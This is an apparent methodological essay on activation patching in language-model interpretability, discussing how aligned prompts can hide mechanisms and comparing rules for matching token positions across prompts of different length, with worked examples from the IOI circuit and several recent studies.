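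With three examples in the prompt, their circuit gave the right capital 79% of the time. Patching from lists in which random words replaced the countries lowered this to 58%, while patching from lists with other countries gave 80%. They concluded that the earlier words lead the model to expect a country, and that the model doesn't need information from them about which country it was. If the replacement lists had also differed in length or format, the drop to 58% would have been much harder to interpret.

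A template also makes it easy to produce corrupted prompts that the model handles normally. In the IOI task, swapping the second "John" for "Mary" gives another valid IOI sentence, as likely to occur in the dataset as the original. On 500 clean prompts, Zhang and Nanda found that the name mover heads gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the indirect object. After the swap, the heads kept the same pattern with the two names exchanged.

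Random noise needs no matching prompt, but it disturbed the model in ways that the swap did not. Under noise, a first-layer head that detects repeated names appeared to harm the model's performance, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps. Zhang and Nanda saw that the head had lost most of its usual attention to the earlier name. A researcher without a template might well have drawn the wrong conclusion about this head.

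Position labels are also easy to check on a template. Once a researcher has confirmed that position 10 holds the second mention of the subject and that every filler is one token, the label is right for every prompt in that frame. In free text, the researcher has to label each sentence separately, and a mistake produces no error message. Averages over a template's prompts are also less noisy, since random differences between the names tend to cancel out over hundreds of prompts.

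These advantages are a stronger argument for fixed frames than for one-token words. A researcher can vary the length of the names within a frame and still know the role of every word. Restricting words to one token makes the indices match, but it also means choosing them by a property unrelated to the task.

### Which words pass the filter

Byte-pair encoding gives single tokens to frequent strings, so one-token words are common words, and one-token names are mostly short names common in English text. Using only one-token names also excludes any processing the model does to combine the tokens of a longer name. Findings about "Mary" and "John" may not hold for names the model has rarely seen.

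A rule that requires only equal token counts is less restrictive. It allows long names if a partner of the same length exists, as in Zhang and Nanda's factual pairs. Depending on the comparison, it can even favour rare words. Mo and colleagues compared real drug names with nonsense names, which usually split into many tokens. A well-known drug name of one or two tokens would seldom have the same token count as a nonsense name of similar spelling, while an obscure drug name would match more easily. Their filter may therefore have removed familiar drugs rather than unfamiliar ones.

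This could affect their results, because models treat the two groups differently. Mo and colleagues counted how often each drug occurs in OLMo's training text. The more often a drug occurred, the more the model's answers depended on its complete name (a correlation of 0.17 in the multiple-choice test and 0.19 in the open-ended one). In the multiple-choice test, the model also relied less on the ending of a drug's name the more often the drug occurred (a correlation of −0.21). A patching set of mostly rare drugs would therefore contain more cases in which the model relies on the ending, and the patching results would overstate how general this shortcut is.

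One of their checks suggests that any such bias is small. They compared how much a model relies on each drug's ending with how far the tokenizer's split is from the boundary between stem and ending, and with how many tokens the name has relative to an ideal split. They found no significant correlation for any of three models on either of two tasks. But this check covers the drugs in general rather than the 56 endings that passed the filter, and it doesn't test whether drugs with those endings are rarer than the rest.

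Mo and colleagues don't compare the drugs they kept with the drugs they dropped, though they have the data to do it. Their counts of how often each drug occurs in the training text range from zero for 37 drugs to at least a million for 28. Comparing the counts for the 56 with those for the other 597 would show whether the filter favors common or rare drugs.

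## Mechanisms that aligned prompts cannot reveal

Losing prompts to filters is a practical problem, and a larger pool of words can often solve it. Aligned prompts also have a limit that more data cannot remove, because alignment keeps certain things the same in both runs and patching detects only differences. The argument has three premises:

1. A patch replaces an activation in one run with the activation at the matching position in the other run. If the two activations are equal, the output stays the same.
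2. The two prompts in an aligned pair have the same length, the same token boundaries and the same role at each position.
3. If a computation depends only on length, boundaries and roles, it gives the same result in both runs.

It follows that patching such a computation has no effect, however much the model relies on it. If an activation is the sum of a part s that comes from what the prompts share and a part d that comes from what differs, then

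clean − corrupted = (s + d_clean) − (s + d_corrupted) = d_clean − d_corrupted

and s drops out. Real activations need not split this neatly, but the argument only needs some of the model's work to be the same in both runs.

Patching between aligned prompts can still identify a head that relies on position, even though it doesn't reveal the rule by which the head attends. The previous token heads in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, for example, always attend one token back. At the token after the first "John", such a head writes information about "John", while in a prompt with other names it writes information about another name, so patching its output has an effect. Patching only its queries, which determine where it attends, would probably have almost no effect, because they direct the head one token back in both prompts.

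Alignment can hide a mechanism in three ways:

- Cancelled: the mechanism produces the same output in both runs, so exchanging the outputs changes nothing.
- Confounded: the patch has an effect, but several different mechanisms would produce that effect on these prompts.
- Never exercised: the prompts contain nothing that the mechanism works on.

### Cancelled: the same output in both runs

The clearest example comes from a study by Miller and colleagues of small transformers whose algorithms are known in advance. The transformers were made with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into a network's weights. One of them, X-Proportion, reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are "x".

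The model needs only one MLP and one attention head. The MLP marks each "x", and the head averages the marks over all positions up to the current one. The head also receives the input directly, through an edge that carries both the letters and the positional encodings. The model uses only the encodings from this edge, presumably to work out which letters come earlier, since a compiled model may not have GPT-2's built-in restriction against attending to later tokens.

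Resampling tests whether this edge belongs to the circuit by replacing its value with the one it has on a second string, here "z, w, w, y, x". At position 2, the edge then carries "w" and "position 2" instead of "x" and "position 2". The head ignores the letter, so its output doesn't change. Zero ablation removes both the letter and the position. The last column below assumes that the head then averages over all five letters.

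| Position | Letter | Normal output | Edge resampled | Edge set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | y | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | z | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.4 |
| 4 | x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 5 | w | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The edge is irrelevant by the first test but essential by the second. This discrepancy had already led researchers to misjudge three automatic circuit-finding algorithms, which they scored against a "true" circuit that included the edge. All three algorithms used resampling or an approximation of it, so they seemed to miss part of the circuit. Miller and colleagues removed the edge from the reference circuit and adapted two of the algorithms to score edges instead of whole components. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly.

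Something similar happens in a trained model. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small send a token signal (which name to avoid) and a position signal (which position to avoid). The swapped-name and random-name results of Wang and colleagues belong to a set of six, all from source sentences of the same length as the originals. The table gives the logit difference after each patch:

| Names in the source sentence | Subject first mentioned in its original place | Subject first mentioned in the other name's place |
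|---|---|---|
| Same subject as the original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random names | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Subject and indirect object exchanged | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple formula fits these numbers:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T

P is 1 if the position signal is the original one and −1 if it is inverted. T is 1 for the original token signal, 0 for a random one and −1 for an inverted one. The position signal has more than twice as much effect as the token signal. The formula's average error is 7% of the original logit difference, and all six measured values are slightly higher than it predicts.

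The table also shows how much a corrupted prompt can hide. There are two easy ways to turn "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" into a sentence whose answer is "John":

- "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" changes the subject's name and also its place among the first two names. Patching the S-inhibition heads from sentences of this kind lowers the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16.
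- "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" changes the name but leaves the subject in second place. The same patch lowers the logit difference only to 1.77.

Both corrupted prompts align with the original and reverse the answer, but the second yields about a quarter of the effect (a drop of 1.78 instead of 6.71). The position signal is the same in the original and the second corrupted prompt, so it cancels. Heimersheim and Nanda list both corruptions in their advice on IOI and note that the second traces the value of the indirect object but not its position.

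For some heads, nearly the whole effect cancels when only the names change. The duplicate token heads and induction heads supply the position signal that the S-inhibition heads pass on. When Wang and colleagues patched in the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads from sentences with altered positions, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. When they kept the positions and changed the names, the fall was less than 8% as large. A researcher who only replaced names would have had little reason to include these heads in the circuit.

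Reordering the names in a prompt can't reveal mechanisms that depend only on what all the prompts have in common. Every IOI sentence, clean or corrupted, ends where a name would fit, so patching between them can't show why the model predicts a name at all. Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model predict a name, and mean ablation if it should include only the mechanism that selects which name.

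Zero ablation can disrupt the model, so it isn't a neutral way to recover computation that cancels between aligned prompts. A component that matters under zero ablation but not under resampling may compute something that all the prompts share, or its apparent importance may come from the disruption. Telling these apart takes a further experiment.

### Confounded: several descriptions of one position

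In the IOI sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the second "John" is at position 10 and the final "to" is at position 14. Imagine two attention heads that affect the answer only through what they write at the final "to":

- The offset head always attends four tokens back.
- The role head attends to the subject of the last clause, wherever it is.

Both heads attend to the second "John". If they also write the same thing when they read the same state, patching either one gives the same score for every pair of names. Their attention patterns don't distinguish them either, because both point to position 10. Averaging over a thousand pairs built from this sentence template shrinks the error bars, but the two heads' scores remain identical.

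The two heads behave differently if we insert "cold" to make "John gave a cold drink to", which moves the final "to" to position 15. The role head still attends to "John", but the offset head now attends to "gave". If the clean and corrupted prompts both use this longer frame, they still align. The offset head then attends to "gave" in both runs, so patching it has almost no effect, while the role head's score is unchanged.

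A third imaginary head, which always attends to position 10, would also have looked the same in the original frame. A word at the start of the sentence separates it from the other two:

| Sentence | Offset head attends to | Role head attends to | Position-10 head attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | John | John | John |
| When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a cold drink to | gave | John | John |
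| So when Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | John | John | the comma |

When all prompts share a single template, patching results cannot show whether a head follows a token's absolute index, its distance from the end or its grammatical role. Researchers usually label positions by role ("S2" rather than "position 10"), so they can easily conclude that the head follows role even when the results fit the other two explanations equally well.

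In Greater-Than prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", the last two digits of the start year (here "41") are always at position 8 and four tokens before the end. Patching within that dataset therefore can't distinguish a head that attends to the end of the start year wherever it appears from one that attends four tokens back.

The IOI dataset is better in this respect because its fifteen frames have different endings. Some end in "John said to" and others in "John wanted to give a drink to", so the distance from the second mention of the subject to the end ranges from two to six tokens. A head that attends at a fixed offset would therefore attend to the right word in only some frames. Partial alignment, in which examples share a few roles but differ in length, can thus give better evidence about roles than full alignment.

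The IOI results don't show what the position signal encodes. When Wang and colleagues swapped the first two names, three properties of the subject's first mention changed together: its index, its distance from the second mention, and whether it was the first or second name in the sentence. Adding longer prefixes left the logit difference almost unchanged, which is evidence against the absolute index. But the prefixes also left the distance and the order of the names the same, so this test can't distinguish between those two.

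Inserting a word between the two mentions of "John" would show whether the signal means "six tokens back" or "the second name". In "When Mary and John went back to the store, John gave a drink to", the second "John" is seven tokens after the first instead of six. If the signal means "six tokens back", copying it from the original sentence into this one would make the name movers avoid "went". If it means "the second name", they would still avoid "John".

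### Never exercised: words of one token

A dataset can also miss a mechanism because its prompts never trigger it. Prompts that use only one-token words may have this problem. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) studies how models copy text that appeared earlier in the prompt, a case where the number of tokens matters.

Earlier work attributed copying to induction heads that copy one token at a time. Suppose a prompt contains "waxwing", split into "w", "ax" and "wing", and later another "w". An induction head at the second "w" attends to the earlier "ax" and raises the probability that "ax" comes next. Feucht and colleagues call this a token induction head. They argue that models also have concept induction heads, which attend to the last token of a word and copy the whole word.

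They looked for concept induction heads with a patching experiment:

1. The clean prompt contains a run of random tokens followed by a name of several tokens. After a line break, the same random tokens appear again, followed by the first token of the name.
2. The corrupted prompt has the same second half, but other random tokens replace the whole first half, so there is no earlier name to copy.
3. The researchers copy one head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run at the last random token before the name. They then measure the rise in the probability of the name's second token, two steps ahead.

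A head that copies only the next token should have little effect on the probability of the token after it, so a large rise in that probability suggests that the head carries the whole name. The search for token induction heads used random tokens in place of the name and measured the probability of the next token.

Every head in four models was scored on copying single tokens and on copying names, using 1,024 names. Few heads ranked high on both, and the two scores were either uncorrelated or negatively correlated across heads. In Llama-2-7b, heads that copied single tokens tended to attend to the next token (a correlation of 0.63), and heads that copied names tended to attend to the last token of the name (0.44). The second correlation is modest, and a few heads seemed to copy both.

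Feucht and colleagues found stronger evidence by disabling the heads. They gave the models lists of ten words to copy or translate and replaced the outputs of the top-scoring heads with their averages. In Llama-2-7b, disabling concept induction heads impaired translation and the production of synonyms and antonyms but left exact copying intact. Disabling token induction heads destroyed the model's ability to copy nonsense but left those three tasks largely unaffected. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly. In Pythia-6.9b, disabling token induction heads also impaired translation, and the researchers could not explain why.

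If every word had been one token long, the next token would also have been the last token of the next word, so the two kinds of head would have attended to the same place and been much harder to tell apart. The patching test would also have failed, because a one-token name has no second token to predict.

Feucht and colleagues repeated the disabling experiment in Llama-2-7b with word length held constant. Disabling concept induction heads hurt translation less for one-token French words than for longer ones, though the gap between translation and exact copying was still visible. They suggest that token induction heads can help with translation when each word is a single token. One-token words would therefore have made the concept induction heads look less important, without hiding them completely.

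This experiment was also aligned, because random tokens replaced the first half one for one. It revealed the mechanism because the names had several tokens, which aligned pairs allow as long as the token counts match. This is a reason to match token counts rather than use only one-token words, even though one-token words are easier to find. The experiment's four models did not include GPT-2 small, so it doesn't show whether longer names would change the IOI circuit. Information flow routes, a method that analyses a single prompt, also finds heads that merge the pieces of a word.

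### Never exercised: long lists

List length can also matter. To answer "Ann likes soup, Ben likes rice. Who likes rice?", a model has to track which name goes with which food, a task researchers call binding. The usual account was that models retrieve the answer by position, finding that "rice" is in the second pair and then looking up the name in that pair. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, point out that the strongest evidence for this came from lists of two or three pairs. Studies with seven pairs had also found the positional mechanism, but it predicted the models' behaviour poorly.

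They compared it with two alternatives. In the lexical mechanism, the model uses the word in the question to find its partner. In the reflexive mechanism, the model carries a pointer to the answer word itself. To separate the three, they built pairs of prompts in which each mechanism leads to a different answer. The following pair is an invented one of the same design:

| Group | First prompt | Second prompt |
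|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann likes soup | Ben likes soup |
| 2 | Ben likes rice | Ann likes plums |
| 3 | Cara likes plums | Cara likes rice |
| 4 | Dan likes bread | Dan likes bread |
| Question | What does Dan like? | What does Ann like? |

The researcher copies the state at the last token of the second prompt into the first prompt, at a layer just before the model looks up the answer. If the state means "the second group", the model should answer "rice". If it means "Ann's partner", the model should answer "soup". If it is a pointer to "plums", the model should answer "plums". If the patch does nothing, the answer is still "bread".

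With lists of twenty groups, the positional mechanism controlled the answer when it pointed to the first or last group. In the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms accounted for many of the others, and the rest were mostly words from groups near the one the positional mechanism pointed to. The pattern held in nine models from three families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers tested all nine models on two kinds of list and two of the models on ten kinds.

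Gur-Arieh and colleagues then fitted formulas that predict how likely the model is to choose each group after a patch, and scored the predictions on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. Their formula combining all three mechanisms averaged 0.95 in Gemma-2 2B. A formula that always picks the group indicated by position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 scored by treating all groups as equally likely.

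The researchers tested lists of every length from 3 to 20 groups in two models and found that the positional mechanism became less effective in the middle of the list as the list grew. Short lists could not have shown this, because a list of two groups has no middle and a list of three has only one middle group.

Earlier studies of short lists had also tested only questions about the last word in each group, such as the food in "Ann likes soup". The model hardly needs the reflexive mechanism for these questions. Leaving it out of the formula lowered the score only from 0.94 to 0.92, compared with a drop from 0.95 to 0.69 for questions about the first word. This is because attention only looks backwards. Information about "soup" can't reach the state at "Ann", which comes earlier, so the model needs another way to find "Ann" from "soup".

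A list with more groups also contains more tokens, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested which of the two was responsible. They padded the shorter lists with sentences such as "this is a known fact" until they were as long as the twenty-group lists. The results stayed close to those without padding, so the number of groups mattered most. But length also had an effect, at least in very long prompts. With far more padding, up to 10,000 tokens in total, the lexical mechanism weakened, and the position signal almost disappeared in the first half of the list, except for the first group.

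Researchers who patch every position have a practical reason to keep lists short, because each extra group adds words whose token counts have to match. But alignment doesn't make short lists necessary. Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched only the last token in their main experiments, which requires very little alignment.

### Controls, order and length

One could object that this is what a control is for. An experimenter keeps length and wording constant so that neither can change the output. A drug trial isn't considered flawed for failing to show the effect of something that both groups received. Heimersheim and Nanda state that patching results apply only to the prompts under study.

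I think this objection mostly succeeds for cancelled mechanisms. Researchers can legitimately ask how a model chooses between two names given a sentence of a certain form, and a circuit that leaves out the handling of that form can be a correct answer. But it would be a mistake to present it as the complete circuit for the task.

The objection is weaker for confounded mechanisms. A control rules out explanations based on what stayed the same, but it doesn't establish which description fits what changed. If the subject is always at position 10, holding its position constant doesn't justify the claim that a head attends to subjects rather than to position 10. When the prompts never exercise a mechanism, the result still holds for the two-item lists or one-token words tested, but it isn't evidence about other cases.

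Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes between prompts when exploring, but a wide range of prompts when confirming a circuit, so that every variable in the proposed circuit varies. Some variables can vary without breaking alignment. For example, Wang and colleagues could invert the position signal because swapping two one-token names leaves every other token in place.

An extra word in only one prompt shifts every later token, as "Annabel" did. Adding a word elsewhere in the other prompt makes the total lengths equal, but the tokens between the two added words stay misaligned.

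Varying length between pairs, as in the test with "cold" or the lists of 3 to 20 groups, can still show whether a head keeps its effect as the prompts get longer. But a signal that depends only on length, such as a count of the tokens between two names, has the same value in both prompts of a pair, so it cancels. Isolating it requires a patch between prompts of different lengths, as in Wang and colleagues' test with longer prefixes. They could do this because the S-inhibition heads act at the last token, which is easy to find in both sentences. Patching other positions would require a rule for matching tokens whose indices differ.

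## Matching positions between prompts of different length

When a researcher deliberately inserts or deletes words, the exact position map is easy to work out. If "The door is open" becomes "The door is not open", the first three words keep their positions and "open" moves from position 4 to position 5. The word "not" has no partner, so patching can copy any state except the one at that position.

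The token without a counterpart in the other prompt is often the one under study. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* patches damaged and intact positions separately and compares the average logit change per position. If words were deleted, an exact map still pairs all the intact words, but the corrupted run has no positions for the deleted words' states. If distractors were inserted, the corrupted run has positions for them, but the clean run has no states to copy there.

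Many prompt pairs have no exact position map, because they differ in many places or contain text that the model generated. Researchers then choose a rule for pairing positions, and each rule rests on an assumption about which tokens play the same role.

### Matching by role

One rule is to name a few token roles, find each role in both prompts, and copy states only between tokens that share a role. Meng and colleagues made an early list of such roles in their work on factual recall, so that they could average over statements whose subjects differ in length. The six roles were the first, middle and last tokens of the subject, the first token after it, the remaining tokens, and the last token of the prompt. Meng and colleagues corrupted the prompts with noise, which doesn't change the length, so they needed the roles only for averaging.

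In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) matched positions by role to copy states between different indices. They studied how Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct tracks how much text remains before a target length. In their first experiment, the prompts asked for a sentence with a given length and last word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". They patched two roles, the number and the "-word" that follows it.

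These prompts match easily, but the sentences that the model writes have different lengths. The experiment therefore needed a comparison point in the output. For a pair that asks for six and ten words, say, it works like this:

1. Keep the pair only if the two outputs begin with the same five words.
2. Cut the ten-word output after those five words.
3. Copy a state from the six-word prompt into the ten-word prompt and measure the logit of "telescope" as the next word.

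Copying the state at "-word" raised this logit sharply from about layer 4. The effect almost disappeared after layer 18, presumably because attention heads at later tokens had already read the length. Three heads in layer 18 read it, and their combined output grows as the sentence approaches its target length.

In the second experiment, the prompts never state a length. They contain two random strings of equal length, each between backticks, and then a third string. The model has to infer from the first two where the third should end. The strings had 10 to 24 characters in the clean prompts and 30, 40 or 50 in the corrupted ones. Dunefsky and colleagues suspected that the model stores a string's length at its closing backtick, so they copied the activations there and nowhere else. If a string took 8 tokens in the clean prompt and 26 in the corrupted one (invented counts), the positions would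 be:

| Role | Clean position | Corrupted position |
|---|---|---|
| Opening backtick, first string | 20 | 20 |
| Closing backtick, first string | 29 | 47 |
| Opening backtick, second string | 31 | 49 |
| Closing backtick, second string | 40 | 76 |

The patch copies position 29 to position 47 and position 40 to position 76. Copying each position to the same position number would have put the state of a closing backtick into the middle of a random string.

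After the patch, the model predicted that the third string would end at about the clean length, nearly as accurately as when it read the clean prompt. If the clean and corrupted strings had been the same length, this signal would have cancelled out.

Matching by role assumes that the researcher has listed the right roles. The experiment shows that copying states from the closing backticks is enough to set the predicted length. Other tokens may also store the length, but the experiment did not copy states from them. Matching by role also assumes that a state still works at its new index, which was evidently true for the stored length.

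### Padding inside segments

Role matching works well for short prompts with a few recognisable tokens, but it is harder to apply to reasoning models, which write hundreds or thousands of tokens before they answer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, patched activations in such text in three small models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. Their questions come in pairs with opposite answers, such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and whether a hexagon has 5 or 6 sides. Each model wrote its own reasoning and answer for both questions, so the two texts usually differed in length.

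To align the clean and corrupted prompts, the researchers first replaced the closing phrases of the reasoning and of the answer with standard ones. They then added padding tokens, the placeholders that software normally uses to make all texts in a batch the same length, to the start of the shorter version of each segment. For example, if the clean reasoning had 412 tokens and the corrupted reasoning had 380, they would add 32 padding tokens to the start of the corrupted reasoning. The first 32 clean tokens would then be paired with padding, and the remaining tokens would be matched by their distance from the end of the segment.

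The researchers patched only the closing phrase of the reasoning and a few tokens at the end of the answer, where the wording was the same in both texts. In the pentagon example, patching the number in the closing phrase raised the normalised effect to about 0.5. This effect faded in later layers, at about the depth where patches at the end of the answer began to have an effect.

This rule is reliable only if padding is harmless. But models rarely process text with placeholders in the middle, and later tokens can attend to them unless the software masks them. Padding can also increase the distance between the question and the answer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues note that the alignment can change the model's predicted answer, so they discarded samples whose absolute logit difference was above 5 after alignment.

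It isn't clear that this filter removes the samples that padding affects. A logit difference of 5 means that the model gives one answer about 150 times the probability of the other, so the rule, taken literally, removes the samples with the most confident predictions. It would keep a sample that padding moved from +4 to −4, which reverses the answer, and remove one that stayed at +6. The threshold may instead apply to the change caused by padding. That would make more sense, but the filter would still keep a sample that moved from +2 to −2. Comparing the predicted answer before and after padding would be a more direct check.

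The samples were small even before the logit filter. OpenAI's o1 model generated 200 question pairs, of which 103 had single-token answers under all three tokenizers. After the researchers removed the pairs with overlong reasoning, 59, 67 and 22 remained for the three models. The researchers don't report how many of these the logit filter removed.

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses a simpler kind of padding for open-ended text, where there may be no single right answer. It pads the model's input to the length of a response sampled from the model. Each index in one sequence then matches an index in the other, but the tokens at matching indices may not have the same role.

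### Interpolating between markers

Padding from the left favours the end of a segment. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* treats both ends equally. It matches each section label, such as SITUATION or TASK, to the same label in the other prompt, and stretches or shrinks the text between two labels to fit. If label k is at position a(k) in the clean prompt and b(k) in the corrupted one, linear interpolation has this general form:

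π(i) = b(k) + (i − a(k)) × (b(k+1) − b(k)) / (a(k+1) − a(k))

Here i lies between labels k and k+1, and the result has to be rounded to a whole position.

Suppose that one section reads "OPTION: $500,000 in ten years" in the clean prompt and "OPTION: $900 in ten years" in the corrupted one (an invented pair). If the tokenizer splits "500,000" into three tokens, the sections have nine and seven tokens. Counting from 0 at the label, π(i) = i × 7/9. The table compares this map with padding from the left:

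| Clean token | i × 7/9 | Partner by interpolation | Partner by left padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPTION | 0 | OPTION | (padding) |
| : | 0.78 | : | (padding) |
| $ | 1.56 | $ | OPTION |
| 500 | 2.33 | $ | : |
| , | 3.11 | 900 | $ |
| 000 | 3.89 | in | 900 |
| in | 4.67 | ten | in |
| ten | 5.44 | ten | ten |
| years | 6.22 | years | years |

Interpolation aligns positions correctly near the labels but not in the middle, where it pairs "000" with "in". Left padding aligns them correctly only from "000" onwards. A role-based rule that uses the last token of the amount would pair "000" with "900" and leave "500" and the comma unmatched.

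Interpolation assumes that the extra tokens are spread evenly over the section, but they often sit in one place, such as a longer number. If two sections have the same length, the formula only shifts them, so identical text matches exactly.

In the study's worked example, the corrupted prompt lacks a whole section. The clean prompt has 166 tokens, including a sentence at positions 83 to 106 that sets a time horizon of 8 months. The corrupted prompt omits this sentence and has 142 tokens. The model chooses $20,000 in 6 months with the sentence and $500,000 in 10 years without it. The prompts are otherwise identical, so position 107 in the clean prompt corresponds to position 83 in the corrupted one. Clean positions 83 to 106 have no counterpart, and the map assigns them to the next section, ACTION. Tokens in that section of the corrupted prompt therefore have two clean partners, their true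 one and one from the missing sentence.

When the researchers copied clean states into the corrupted run, recovery peaked around positions 130 to 140, where the model writes its choice. Copying corrupted states into the clean run instead did the most damage around positions 95 to 105, where the deadline is. They conclude that the model stores the deadline in one place and reads it in another.

This is plausible, but the map may account for part of the difference. Copying clean states into the corrupted run puts the deadline's states at the positions of ACTION tokens, where later heads may not attend for deadline information. Copying corrupted states into the clean run replaces the deadline's states with states from unrelated text, and almost any replacement would remove the deadline information. A corrupted prompt with a neutral 24-token sentence in place of the deadline would help separate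 the two explanations, because the identity map would then work.

### Moving a state to a chosen position

The rules above pair tokens that are supposed to do the same job. A researcher can also drop this requirement and copy a state to any position of interest. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, copied states from every token of a model's written reasoning into the last position of a prompt that asks for the answer alone. If n is the length of the second prompt, the map is

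π(i) = n for every i

If a reasoning text occupies positions 61 to 210 and the second prompt has 55 tokens, each of the 150 states is patched separately into position 55, the last position of the second prompt. Mehrafarin and colleagues did this at every other layer and let the model continue writing. They used 1,319 arithmetic word problems from the GSM8K test set, with the same question in both prompts.

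Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model from the same family as Dunefsky and colleagues' model, solved 84.6% of the problems with written reasoning and 8.7% without it. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one patch led to the right answer. That result is less impressive because each problem allowed many attempts. Patching a 150-token reasoning text at 16 layers gives 2,400 attempts. On average, a single patch succeeded about 20% of the time in early layers and about 30% in later ones.

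Mehrafarin and colleagues also ran a control on 100 problems. They took about 65,000 patches that had worked and replaced each state with a random vector of the same norm. The answer was still right 20.7% of the time, so the content of the state matters for a typical patch. But the control averaged about 650 patches per problem, so if one in five still works with a random vector, the share of problems with at least one success could be high even if the states held no useful content.

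It is also unclear what information the successful patches transfer. They may only make the model start to reason in writing, which is enough to solve most of these problems because the second prompt contains the whole question. Outputs with full written reasoning were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% for outputs that gave only an answer.

In one example, the problem asks how long 720 grams of food lasts for three cats that each eat 60 grams twice a day. The original reasoning left out the number of cats and gave 6 days. Patching in an early state from the word "need" made the model continue in mid-sentence, "need to find out how many days", and work out the correct answer, 2. The simplest explanation is that the model solved the problem from scratch, using the question in its own prompt.

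Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, did something similar with single attention heads in a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Their prompts lead the model to write "The answer is" with or without reasoning before it. They copied a head's output at each reasoning token to the position right after that phrase in the run without reasoning. Patching one head at a time had little effect, but patching a combined set of heads moved the output towards that of the reasoning run. Outputs copied from the reasoning about a different problem had a weaker effect, which suggests that such patches partly carry a general signal to reason. Random activations did not have the same effect.

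Cross-position patching assumes that a state means the same thing wherever it is placed. It can show which effects a state is sufficient to produce at the receiving position, but not which position in the second prompt would normally hold the state's information, because the researcher chose the position.

### Matching by place in the response

If the model's output is the same in both runs, its tokens can be matched exactly, whatever the lengths of the two prompts. With prompts of n and m tokens, the response token number t is at position n + t in one run and m + t in the other, so

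π(n + t) = m + t

For prompts of 400 and 415 tokens, the tenth token of the response is at positions 410 and 425.

*Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) used this rule to study user suggestions. Im and colleagues asked two models, Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, whether the author of a post about an ethical conflict was in the wrong. Some prompts added that the user thinks so. The models would normally write different responses to the two prompts, so Im and colleagues took one response and ran the model on it after each prompt. Over the response, only the internal states and the next-token probabilities then differed.

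They measured the gap between the two runs with KL divergence, which is 0 for identical probability distributions and grows as they become more different. Recovery is the share of this gap that a patch closes. If a patch reduced the average divergence from 0.50 to 0.42 (invented numbers), recovery would be 16%.

They patched two groups of tokens. The first was the final question, which comes between the suggestion and the response. Its wording is the same in both prompts, so its tokens can be matched by counting backwards from the start of the response. The second was filler in the response, mainly line breaks, indentation and punctuation. Patching only the filler recovered about 11% in Gemma, and patching only the question recovered about 11% in DeepSeek. Patching both groups recovered 16.2% in Gemma and 19.3% in DeepSeek. Patching the same number of random tokens recovered between about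 an eighth and a half as much.

The random control shows that these tokens matter more than others, but about four fifths of the effect remains unexplained. One reason may be that the prompt still contains the suggestion after patching (or still lacks it, when patching in the other direction), and later layers can use information from every unpatched position.

A second experiment also suggests that a state that is correct in one context may not have the same effect after a different prompt. Im and colleagues trained a small network to edit the states in one run. When trained to reproduce the other run's output probabilities, the network recovered 47.8% of the gap in the DeepSeek model. When trained to reproduce the other run's states instead, it matched the states better but recovered only 20.4%, and in Gemma the recovery could be negative.

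Keeping the response fixed assumes that it is a reasonable reply to both prompts. Im and colleagues partly dealt with this by using responses the model had written to each prompt. But the method measures changes in probability along a given text, so it can't show how the model's own response would have continued once its wording changed.

### Does the choice of map matter?

A May 2026 study of refusal in language models compared several schemes for matching positions and found no significant difference between them. This may not hold for other tasks. Refusal probably depends on what the request is about, and many of the request's tokens can carry this information. A state patched a few positions away from the corresponding position is then still among tokens with similar content.

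Three of the rules give the same pairs at the end of the prompt: counting from the end, padding on the left, and interpolating up to a final marker. If the decisive states are there, an experiment can't distinguish between these rules.

Interpolation can fail on tasks that depend on a single token. Suppose a model chooses between two options based on the amount of money, and by the middle layers only the last token of the amount holds its full value. In the example above, that token is "000" in the clean prompt and "900" in the corrupted one. Left padding would copy the state to the correct position, and the patch could score close to 1. Interpolation would copy the same state to "in" and leave the corrupted amount intact, so the patch might score close to 0. A researcher who used only interpolation could wrongly conclude that the amount doesn't matter. A map that missed the closing backtick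 by one token could fail in the same way on the random strings of Dunefsky and colleagues.

Mehrafarin and colleagues compared receiving positions on 64 questions by copying reasoning states to each position in the second prompt. The last position consistently gave the largest effect. But they measured the effect by how far the probability of the model's original answer fell, and a patch that only disrupts the model also lowers that probability. The comparison therefore shows where the model is most sensitive to a patch, which may not be where the copied information is most useful.

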